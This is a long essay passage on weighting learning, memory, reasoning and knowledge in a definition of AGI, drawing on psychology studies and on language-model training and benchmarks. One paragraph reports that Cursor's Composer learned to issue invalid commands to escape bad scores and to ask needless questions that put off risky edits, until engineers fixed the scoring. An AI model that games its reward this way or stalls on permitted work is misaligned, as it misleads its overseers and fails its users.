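The argument for extra weight also includes the claim that memory storage produces knowledge. This seems at least partly true, since people soon lose knowledge they don't store. But memory comes in several kinds, and a person can lose one of them and go on learning.

H.M. lost the ability to form most new memories as an adult, after a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. He learned hardly any new words afterwards. *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory*, by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997), described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged much earlier in life, one around birth, one at age four and one at age nine. They could not reliably say what had happened during the day, remember appointments or find their way around familiar places.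 This condition is now called developmental amnesia.

All three nevertheless went to mainstream schools and learned to read and write, and their language and factual knowledge were in the average or low average range. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues concluded that memory for facts can develop largely without memory for events, perhaps because memory for facts depends on brain tissue around the hippocampus that the injuries had spared.

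The neuroscientists Larry Squire and Stuart Zola objected in 1998 that the three still had some memory for events, which might have been enough for them to learn facts they met repeatedly. They might also have known much more without the injuries. Three cases are too few to settle this, but on either account, the three gained an ordinary amount of knowledge from years of lessons even though they could barely remember any particular lesson.

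So a person with a poor memory for recent events can still build up knowledge, as long as something else stores the facts. Many of the storage points in the AGI score are for recalling a story, a film or a conversation two days later, and these young people would probably have lost most of those points. Their marks would have badly underestimated what they could learn at school. A test of facts taught repeatedly over several weeks would come closer to measuring the kind of storage that produced their knowledge.

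## Whether learning ability or existing knowledge better predicts performance

Reasoning probably helps people gain knowledge, but either could matter more once they sit an exam or start a job. A definition of AGI that measures only what a system can do now should favour whichever leads to better performance on most real tasks, so even that definition would give reasoning a large weight if good reasoners outperformed knowledgeable people.

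### Grades, training and jobs

In 2011, Bennett Postlethwaite combined more than 400 studies from the previous hundred years that compared people's scores on mental tests with their performance in education, job training and work. Tests of crystallized intelligence predicted all three better than tests of fluid intelligence did. For work, this held both overall and in jobs of medium complexity.

Peng, Wang and colleagues report in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relation Between Fluid Intelligence and Reading/Mathematics* that grades at school and college had a correlation of 0.36 with crystallized test scores and 0.26 with fluid ones. Squaring these correlations shows that crystallized scores accounted for about 13% of the differences in grades and fluid scores for about 7%. A teacher could predict little about how a particular pupil will do from either score.

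The comparison of grades is also partly circular. Peng and colleagues object that Postlethwaite's crystallized tests included reading, vocabulary and calculation, which are much of what schools teach and mark. A calculation test, for example, is bound to predict marks in mathematics. But some reasoning tests use words or numbers, so they also partly measure schooling, which can make fluid reasoning look like a better predictor than it is. Peng and colleagues therefore used only non-verbal tests.

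Their objection has less force for jobs, since few supervisors rate their staff on vocabulary. Postlethwaite favoured another explanation, that a crystallized score reflects how well someone has learned in the past. People build a large vocabulary by meeting thousands of words, working out what they mean and remembering them. This takes reasoning, memory, effort and time, while a matrix test measures only reasoning, for perhaps half an hour. If this explanation is right, knowledge tests predict success partly because they measure learning over a long period, and people who want to give learning more weight can also cite the result in support.

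They can claim it more safely for people than for machines, however, since a developer can supply a machine's skill directly, as Chollet objected.

### How ability works through job knowledge

The psychologist John Hunter argued in 1986 that general mental ability affects job performance largely through job knowledge. Able employees learn the work faster and more thoroughly, and this knowledge helps them do it better. General mental ability here means a score on a broad test, not fluid reasoning alone. Murphy (2017) points out in *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* that most of the widely used tests of it mix fluid and crystallized ability.

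For many years, psychologists put the correlation between general ability and job performance at about 0.5. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this was much too high because of a common statistical correction. Researchers can only measure the job performance of people who were hired. If a firm hired the top scorers on a test, its staff all have similar scores, which shrinks the correlation between score and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards.

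The right adjustment depends on how the firm chose its staff. If it hired the top half of its applicants by test score, the spread of scores falls to 60% of what it was, and the correlation should be raised by 67%. But many studies test employees who were hired in some other way, such as by interview. Selection by interview barely changes the spread of test scores, so the correction should usually be less than 10%. An observed correlation of 0.20 would become 0.33 with the large correction and no more than about 0.22 with the small one. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had often applied the large correction to both kinds of study, and admitted that they had made this mistake themselves and taught it to their students.

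Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* sets their revised correlations with job performance beside the well-known 1998 estimates by Schmidt and Hunter:

| What the employer uses | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |

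Estimates from 1998 put general ability slightly ahead of job knowledge as a predictor of job performance, but current estimates put it clearly behind. Some psychologists think the new figure for ability is too low, because it leaves many studies uncorrected. Both correlations vary from one setting to another by more than the difference between them. A job knowledge test makes sense only for applicants who have already had a chance to learn the job, so the two correlations often come from different kinds of people.

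These figures are enough for a rough version of Hunter's path diagram. It has three arrows, one from ability to job knowledge, one from job knowledge to performance, and one straight from ability to performance. Sackett and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.48 between ability and job knowledge, which gives the strength of the arrow between those two. The strengths of the two arrows that end at performance are

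knowledge → performance = (0.40 − 0.31 × 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48²) = 0.33

ability → performance = (0.31 − 0.40 × 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48²) = 0.15.

The route from ability through knowledge has a strength of 0.48 × 0.33 = 0.16. Adding the direct arrow gives 0.31, the whole correlation between ability and performance. About half of the link therefore runs through knowledge. The same calculation with the 1998 estimates gives a different picture:

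| Path | 1998 estimates | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ability → job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Job knowledge → performance | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Ability → performance, directly | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Share of ability's link that runs through knowledge | 29% | 51% |

The calculation combines correlations from separate collections of studies, so the second decimal place means little. It also probably understates how much ability affects performance through knowledge, because no written test captures everything an employee knows about a job, and whatever the test misses is counted as a direct effect of ability. Correlations can't show that ability came before knowledge, so the calculation has to assume it.

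In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, two hundred undergraduates took an ability test and a written test of job knowledge, then ran a simulated truck-dispatching office. Job knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and ability affected performance through that knowledge. Few undergraduates have dispatched trucks, so they had presumably learned most of this recently, which suggests that knowledge can become the better predictor soon after people begin a task.

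Flying seems to be similar. *Predictive Relations Between Cognitive Abilities And Pilot Performance* compared US Air Force applicants' test scores with their later flight training records. Knowledge of aviation was the most robust predictor, though general ability also contributed substantially. Applicants who already knew about aircraft had probably been keen on flying for years, so some of their advantage may be due to interest.

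### Why both sides can claim the result

Someone who values knowledge can point out that it is the more direct cause of performance. An employee with great ability who hasn't learned the job can't do it, and of two people who know the job equally well, the more able one performs only a little better. Someone who values ability can reply that people wouldn't have the knowledge without it. Both arguments fit the same causal diagram, in which ability improves performance mainly by increasing knowledge.

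The diagram also implies weights for a score that adds up ability and job knowledge to predict how well people work now. The best weights are proportional to the two arrows that end at performance, 0.33 for knowledge and 0.15 for ability, so knowledge gets a little over two-thirds of the weight. Ability gets less because the knowledge score already includes much of what ability has contributed, which is the critic's objection about counting the same learning twice.

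When an employer hires trainees, who don't know the job yet, job knowledge can't help to choose between them, and ability has its full correlation of 0.31 with performance. So how much weight ability deserves relative to knowledge depends on whether people have had time to learn the work, even though the causes of performance are the same either way.

### Reasoning, knowledge and mathematics

School mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) collected more than 47,000 correlations from the manuals of 122 published test batteries. They classified the tests using CHC theory and estimated how much each broad ability contributes to five mathematical skills. Fluid reasoning and knowledge were two of the most consistent predictors.

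The table shows how many standard deviations a skill rises when an ability rises by one standard deviation and the other broad abilities stay the same.

| Mathematical skill | Fluid reasoning | Knowledge | Long-term storage | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sense (comparing quantities) | 0.23 | 0.19 | Below 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Fluency with number facts | 0.19 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 | 0.30 |
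| Calculation | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Problem solving | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Reasoning predicts most skills slightly better than knowledge does, but they predict the two most advanced ones nearly equally well. This result favours reasoning more than Postlethwaite's does. One likely reason is that Niileksela and colleagues kept mathematics separate from general knowledge, whereas Postlethwaite counted calculation as crystallized ability.

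More basic mathematical skills mattered more than either. Number sense had an effect of 0.53 on problem solving, about twice that of reasoning, although few of the test batteries measured number sense. Once the model included number sense, calculation and mathematical knowledge, reasoning affected problem solving almost entirely through them. Hunter's diagram has the same structure, with job knowledge in place of these skills. But Niileksela and colleagues based the order of the skills on earlier theories, and their data don't follow anyone over time, so the model's good fit is compatible with that order but doesn't prove it.

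The small numbers for long-term storage are only weak evidence against giving it more weight, because nearly everyone who takes these tests can store new memories fairly well. Reynolds's formula undervalued storage for the same reason.

### Chess positions and a baseball story

These correlations don't show what knowledge does for the person who has it. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess players a position from the middle of a game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Masters did far better than weaker players, but their advantage nearly vanished when the pieces were placed at random. The masters knew what real games look like, so they could remember familiar groups of pieces where a beginner had to remember each piece. They did not have better memories in general.

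In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988), Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie looked for the same effect in children's reading. They chose 64 American pupils aged about 13, half of them good readers and half poor. Half of each group knew a lot about baseball and half knew little. The pupils read an account of half an inning, moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened, and retold the story. The table gives the average number of ideas they recalled in the retelling, out of 197.

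| | High baseball knowledge | Low baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

In Recht and Leslie's study, poor readers who knew baseball recalled far more than good readers who didn't. On average, students who knew baseball recalled 64 more ideas than those who didn't, while good readers recalled 19 more than poor readers. When Recht and Leslie tested all their measures together, the effect of reading ability was not statistically significant, and they concluded that knowledge can make up for poor reading.

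Mark Seidenberg and Molly Farry-Thorn think the experiment can't support that conclusion. In *Some context on context* (2020), they argue that failing to detect an effect of reading ability doesn't show that there is none. Each group had only 16 pupils, and Recht and Leslie had left out poor readers with very weak vocabularies, so the remaining pupils could read most of the words. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn go further and say that the groups did not differ in reading skill at all.

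That last step goes too far, because reading ability probably did help, though less than a third as much as knowledge. The good readers had scored above the 70th percentile on a comprehension test and the poor readers below the 30th. Recht and Leslie did not report a separate test of the retelling scores, but their published averages allow one. It gives an *F* statistic of 7.2 for reading ability, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. (The same calculation for knowledge gives 83.4, almost exactly the figure they published.) Reading ability might have helped more with a harder text. The pupils were in grades 7 and 8, but the story was written at about fifth-grade level, and they could ask about any word they didn't know.

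Knowledge made a very large difference in both experiments, but only within its own subject. Chess masters have no special advantage when the pieces are placed randomly, and the baseball fans would presumably do no better than others with a story about cricket.

Even relevant knowledge doesn't always help. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn describe an experiment in which Bransford and Johnson read people vague passages, including one about arranging things into piles and not doing too many at once. The passage is about washing clothes, but it makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that. Anyone who has done laundry knows enough to understand it, but can't use that knowledge until they realise it applies. A quiz about laundry would not reveal this problem, because its questions would name the subject.

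### When the task is new

Most of the evidence that knowledge is the better predictor comes from people doing work they had trained for, or reading about a subject they had followed for years. A definition of general intelligence also has to cover work people haven't trained for.

A job knowledge test for electricians predicts who will be a good electrician but is useless for choosing a translator. An ability test predicts performance in each job less well than a knowledge test for that job, but the same ability test works to some degree in nearly all jobs. Murphy writes that the most general measures of ability will almost certainly be the best choice for predicting performance in virtually any job. This favours ability as a measure of breadth, unless a system has the relevant knowledge for nearly every job. No person has that much knowledge, but a language model might come much closer.

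General ability also seems to matter more in jobs that are harder to reduce to a routine. With the older corrections, its estimated correlation with job performance is about 0.50 in highly complex jobs, 0.44 in moderately complex ones and 0.32 in simple ones. If Sackett and colleagues are right, all three estimates are too high, but their order may still be correct.

Murphy gives a more direct reason to expect fluid reasoning to matter on new tasks. Studies have linked fluid reasoning to complex problem solving, which means gathering and using new information to solve an unfamiliar problem that can't be handled by routine. Murphy suggests that stored knowledge may contribute less to this skill because it involves acquiring information the person lacks. He infers this from what the skill involves, not from a measured comparison. He also says that people can learn and improve the skill, so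 some of it may be knowledge of how to approach unfamiliar problems, as Lenat and Feigenbaum would have said.

Older employees perform slightly better on average than younger ones, which indirectly supports Postlethwaite's finding. If most jobs depended mainly on fluid reasoning, which declines earlier in life than knowledge does, older employees should perform worse. However, people who do badly at a job often leave it, so the older employees who remain may be unusually good. The comparison is also weak evidence about new tasks, because older employees have usually had years to learn their work. Jobs in which unfamiliar situations keep arising, such as air traffic control, would provide better evidence.

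The most useful experiments would teach people a task, change it without warning, and measure who recovers fastest. The few that exist have not shown a clear advantage for people who reason better. In one, people who reacted and processed information faster learned the original task better. After the task changed, people who had scored higher for cognitive flexibility surprisingly made more errors, and none of the measured abilities predicted how well people relearned it. It is plausible that learning ability matters most when a task changes, but this idea is based more on how fluid reasoning is defined than on measurements of people coping with change.

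## Whether the human order of learning holds for AI

According to investment theory, children can reason before they know much, and they then build up knowledge by reasoning. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues graded seem to have developed in the opposite order, with most of the knowledge coming first. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning, while GPT-5 scored 9 and 7.

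GPT-4's score of zero means that it passed none of the reasoning tests at the level of a well-educated adult, but it may still have had some ability to reason. The scores also don't track one learner over time, as studies of schoolchildren do, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 are separate products. Still, a machine need not learn in the human order, and *Continual Learning* points out that CHC theory doesn't explain how abilities arise.

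### Where a language model learns

In pretraining, a language model gets part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, this process gives the model its grammar, facts and much else.

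Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a problem, perhaps in thousands of steps, and a grader scores the result. As Sutskever explained to Patel, the simplest method applies that one score to every step, so the model learns nothing from an attempt until it ends.

A model's parameters normally stop changing after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, explains that telling a model it did a good job does not change its parameters. When Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember a user, it is using a separate database of earlier chats.

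Developers have a good reason to freeze the parameters. A neural network spreads each fact over many parameters and uses each parameter for many facts, so training it only on new material can suddenly wipe out old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, the structure that H.M. lost most of, while the cortex changes more slowly. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old material in with the new, or train a small set of extra parameters on top of the frozen ones. Transformer reports that the second method works for small updates but not for large new skills.

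If GPT-5 knows organic chemistry, it learned the subject in a training run that ended before its public release. The learner could be the training process, which turned text into skill, or the laboratory, whose staff chose the text and problems and decided which of GPT-4's weaknesses to work on. The AGI score measures only the finished model.

No stage of human life matches pretraining very well. Patel suggested comparing it to a person's first fifteen or so years or to the billions of years of evolution. Sutskever saw some likeness to both but thought that pretraining had no real human counterpart. He said that a fifteen-year-old has met a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that training lies somewhere between evolution and human learning. If he is right, a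 model's knowledge is partly like a baby's eyesight, which came from evolution and not from the baby's own reasoning.

### What frozen parameters do to the argument for storage

The argument for extra weight rests on the premise that reasoning and storage produce other abilities. The part about storage is false for GPT-5, which scored thirty points higher than GPT-4 without any storage. Training gave it abilities that a person would need storage to acquire.

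The earlier calculation of weights from production gives the same answer. It used a matrix *A* to turn this year's abilities into next year's. A model with frozen parameters has the same abilities next year as today, so *A* is the identity matrix *I*, and the value of a point of each ability is

*u*(*I* − *γI*)⁻¹ = *u* ÷ (1 − *γ*).

This divides every ability's direct value by the same number, so the weights are just the direct values, however much the future matters. Reasoning gets no extra weight in a frozen model because it will not produce any further abilities there. The argument for extra weight could still apply to systems that keep useful notes or update their parameters, since the calculation gives a different result for them.

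Training is a kind of storage, since it takes in information and keeps it, but this is a reason to credit the training process. When graders tell a model about a made-up botanist and ask about her two days later, they are testing whether the trained model can retain new information. A model can fail that test even if its training process was excellent.

AI models now help to produce abilities in their successors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. If the laboratory and its models count as one learner, this is a strong case of abilities producing abilities. But the abilities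 that help are presumably programming, reasoning and knowledge of machine learning, and a model can use all of these without remembering anything between sessions.

### How training on text led to learning from a prompt

Pretraining also gave models a way to learn during use. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. Given some solved additions followed by a new one, GPT-3 got every two-digit sum and about 80% of three-digit sums right, with no change to its parameters. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions tested appeared in the training data, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

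OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. But many texts, such as phrase books or stories that name an imaginary animal on the first page, set up a pattern early and then follow it. A model that uses the beginning of such a text to predict the rest makes fewer mistakes, so training favours parameters that let it do this. Brown and colleagues described a slow outer loop, in which training changes the parameters, and a fast inner loop, in which the model adapts within a single passage.

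The inner loop can appear early in training. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that small models acquired much of their in-context learning in one abrupt step near the start, when they formed circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that models learned to use their input when the training data contained many rare items that appeared in clusters, but tended to memorise the items when the same few kept recurring.

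In *Shared Sensitivity to Data Distribution during Learning in Humans and Transformer Networks*, Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) trained people and transformer models on the same rule-learning task. Varied examples helped both to work out the rule, and repeated examples helped both to memorise answers. Only the people benefited from getting the varied examples early.

A model's basic ability to learn from context develops before most of its factual knowledge, so AI does not simply reverse Cattell's order. But this ability is itself a result of training on text, and none of these studies shows that a model then uses it to acquire the rest of its knowledge, as investment theory says people use reasoning.

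### Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning

Much of the improvement in reasoning from GPT-4 to GPT-5 probably came from reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new reasoning ability or brings out ability the model already gained in pretraining.

One way to find out is to give the pretrained model many tries at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on a single try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

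1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in only 2% of tries has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already produce the solution before that training.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on one try, but with enough tries, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made models choose good lines of reasoning more often, without adding new ones.

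That conclusion may depend on how long the training lasts. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many tries the original had, and it improved most where the original had been weakest.

Even so, how much a model learns depends heavily on where it starts. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Meta's Llama stalled at about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen tended to check its work and back out of dead ends. Llama caught up when the researchers showed it examples of these habits beforehand, even if the examples ended in wrong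 answers.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial problems to control everything their models were trained on. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the practice problems were slightly too hard for it, but not when they were far too hard. A model could apply its reasoning in a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little material from that setting.

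All this is close to Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that a learner needs a good deal to start with. It gives weaker support to the claim that *knowledge* produces reasoning, because pretraining text also contains worked solutions, corrections and arguments, from which a model can pick up habits of reasoning along with facts. The Countdown experiment suggests that these habits can matter more than right answers.

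### Long inputs, notes and search

A model with no storage of its own can still work from a long input, saved notes or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Search, for example, hides both that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and that it has no lasting record of its own experiences. They suggest that real storage might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it has new experiences.

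By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends judging the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. The human brain also consists of connected systems with different functions, and nobody asks how intelligent a person would be without one of them. But the paper concedes that this approach makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

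Giving the human comparison group the same tools, as DeepMind recommends, makes the comparison fairer but less informative about storage. Anyone with a notebook can look up a phone number two days later, so a test that allows notebooks would mostly measure how well people and systems take notes. That may be enough for an employer, but if a definition gives storage its own domain, it would make sense to report the result with and without the notes.

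Notes are a better substitute for remembering facts than for acquiring skills. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel imagined a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one tries to play it once, writes notes for the next student, and leaves. He argues that no set of notes will let the last student play well on the first try, however long the line is. He expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

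The saxophone example suits Patel's argument because playing the instrument depends on training the fingers and breath. A language model used at a law firm can already draft a contract, and much of what it lacks, such as which clauses a client always refuses, fits easily into a note. Programming is the best example for the other side. Amodei says that an engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model can take the code as input and start work. Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of the project. Both points seem right, and they suggest that substitutes work well where a job leaves a good written record but badly where people learn it mostly by practice.

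Input length is another limit. Amodei estimates that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. If a job produces 30,000 tokens a day worth keeping, a million-token input would hold about 33 working days, and six months of work would need about four million tokens. Patel noted that input lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens in 2020 to 128,000 in 2023 and much more slowly afterwards. He also noted that users complain of worse results with very long inputs. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem. The hardware has to hold intermediate results for every earlier token, and a model trained only on shorter inputs may handle longer ones poorly.

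### Systems that update their parameters during use

Some commercial systems have begun to learn from their users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor retrained its model Composer on users' reactions. In each round, which took about five hours, Cursor collected billions of tokens of interactions, turned the reactions into scores, adjusted all the model's parameters and tested the new version for faults before releasing it. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

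Composer also learned behavior that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also started asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because the scoring didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. The engineers corrected the scoring in both cases.

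Cursor had already trained its autocomplete model in a similar way, with a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. That model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Other companies sell this kind of training to businesses. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* reports that one of them, Trajectory, updates its customers' models once a week. The founders of Engram, another start-up, discuss their slogan "Our models are always training" in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, though the slogan is little evidence of how much a model improves.

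Composer comes close to continual learning in one respect, because experience in use changes its parameters. But the learning still happens in training, which now runs several times a day. The parameters stay fixed between versions, and each update combines lessons from a huge number of users. A programmer who explains her company's naming rules to Composer in the morning can't count on the afternoon's version to know them. Composer might therefore improve every day and still fail the AGI score's storage tests.

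According to the publication Transformer, Google's research model Titans adds a small memory module that changes its own parameters when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later model HOPE has layers that update at different speeds, so the fast ones can take in new information while the slow ones protect the old. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks HOPE probably just forgets a little less. Google did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings, and the model was tiny compared with commercial ones.

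Reliability is another obstacle. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that companies won't let a model routinely alter itself until they can protect private data, detect deliberate poisoning, prevent forgetting and undo a bad update. Gradient Flow expects such learning to begin in high-volume work with clear feedback, which describes Cursor's business well.

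### What models achieved without continual learning

By late 2026, models with frozen parameters were doing work that would once have seemed to require years of learning on the job. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

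In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the computer-checked proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Even at ten tokens a line, the first version would be 174 million tokens, nearly ninety times the longest inputs that Transformer had reported early in the year. Most of it must therefore have been in files outside the model's input at any one time. Mathematics may be the ideal subject for a system whose memory is outside its parameters, because later steps can safely build on any step that a proof checker has confirmed.

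These achievements are strong evidence that a system without continual learning can do more than repeat what it knows, but weaker evidence that continual learning adds little. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained a body of code to handle a handful of real problems in it. If the same ratio held for the newer tasks, one that takes a skilled newcomer 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. That difference is roughly the value of learning on the job, which a time horizon measured against newcomers leaves out.

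Some work also improved less than programming did. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Lack of storage could partly explain these results, because METR's staff have spent years learning which tests are worth running. But reinforcement learning is also harder to use when nobody can check an answer automatically, and better training might close the gap without learning on the job.

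Reports of models failing to improve with experience mostly come from people trying to use them as employees. Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2025 that he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his show. By February 2026 he rated their choice of clips from a transcript at about seven out of ten. He could not coach them to do better, as he could a person, so he kept hiring people. This is one user's experience, and newer models have overtaken the ones he used. But he objected less to the score than to the models' failure to improve on it, and a better model might start at nine and also fail to improve.

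### Whether continual learning is needed

Patel thinks that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people unless it can learn on the job. He says new employees are often not much use for months and become valuable as they absorb what a company wants. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added an argument based on what AI laboratories were doing. They were paying for training exercises that taught models to use web browsers and to build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if the laboratories were close to a system that learned as people do, because such a system could pick up these skills at work.

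The behaviour he describes has another explanation. It may be cheaper for a company to train a skill into a model once and give copies to millions of users than to have every copy learn the skill, even if every copy could. Medical schools similarly teach anatomy in advance, although their students are able to learn on the job.

Amodei doubts that continual learning is necessary. He thinks broad training and in-context learning may be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", and could bring in trillions of dollars even if they fall short of that. He said that Anthropic's engineers seldom complain about Claude's unfamiliarity with their code. Asked about a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes, he predicted that AI would match one within about one to three years. It would do this by studying past edits and audience comments and asking the staff questions.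 He also thought continual learning had a good chance of being solved within a year or two.

Transformer found similar disagreement among others. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected larger versions of existing systems to become indistinguishable from human learners, while Mowshowitz thought that models could transform society even if they never gained the ability. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected that a solution would take a few more major papers. By Liu's much higher standard, a system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encountered, work out what problem it faced, and learn new things without forgetting what it already knew.

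Amodei and Patel are partly arguing about different claims. Amodei is mainly predicting what AI will be able to accomplish and earn, and the results of 2026 support much of that prediction. Patel is asking whether AI can replace a particular employee who improves over months, which neither a day-long programming task nor a proof can settle. Both could be right, because a system might prove theorems that no person could and still be a worse assistant in its sixth month than a person who had been learning on the job since the first.

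Patel expects that if a company updates its model every day from millions of sessions, training will continue after release and models with different experiences will become less alike. The best model could also extend its lead, because it would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Graders reporting an AGI score would then need to include the test date, and possibly which customer's copy they tested. The claim that learning in use produces a system's other abilities could be true of such a model, unlike GPT-5, and graders could check it by testing the same copy again six months later.

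## What tests of learning in AI systems measure and show

Retesting the same system after six months would show directly whether it had learned from use, but existing tests are much shorter. A game in the ARC-AGI series takes minutes, the storage tests of Hendrycks and colleagues take about two days, and Reynolds's index of durable learning covers a week. The more weight a definition gives to learning, the more a system's total score depends on what these short tests can detect.

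### Puzzles with a hidden rule

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in each closed shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet published the first set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test his idea of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several parts or steps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

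ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this means that two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it. If five in ten people solved each puzzle, the group would still score 100%, but the average person would score 50%.

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results*.

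ARC Prize doubts that better learning explains all of the progress on its puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these, the model will find little that is new in the secret test puzzles. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This is strong evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

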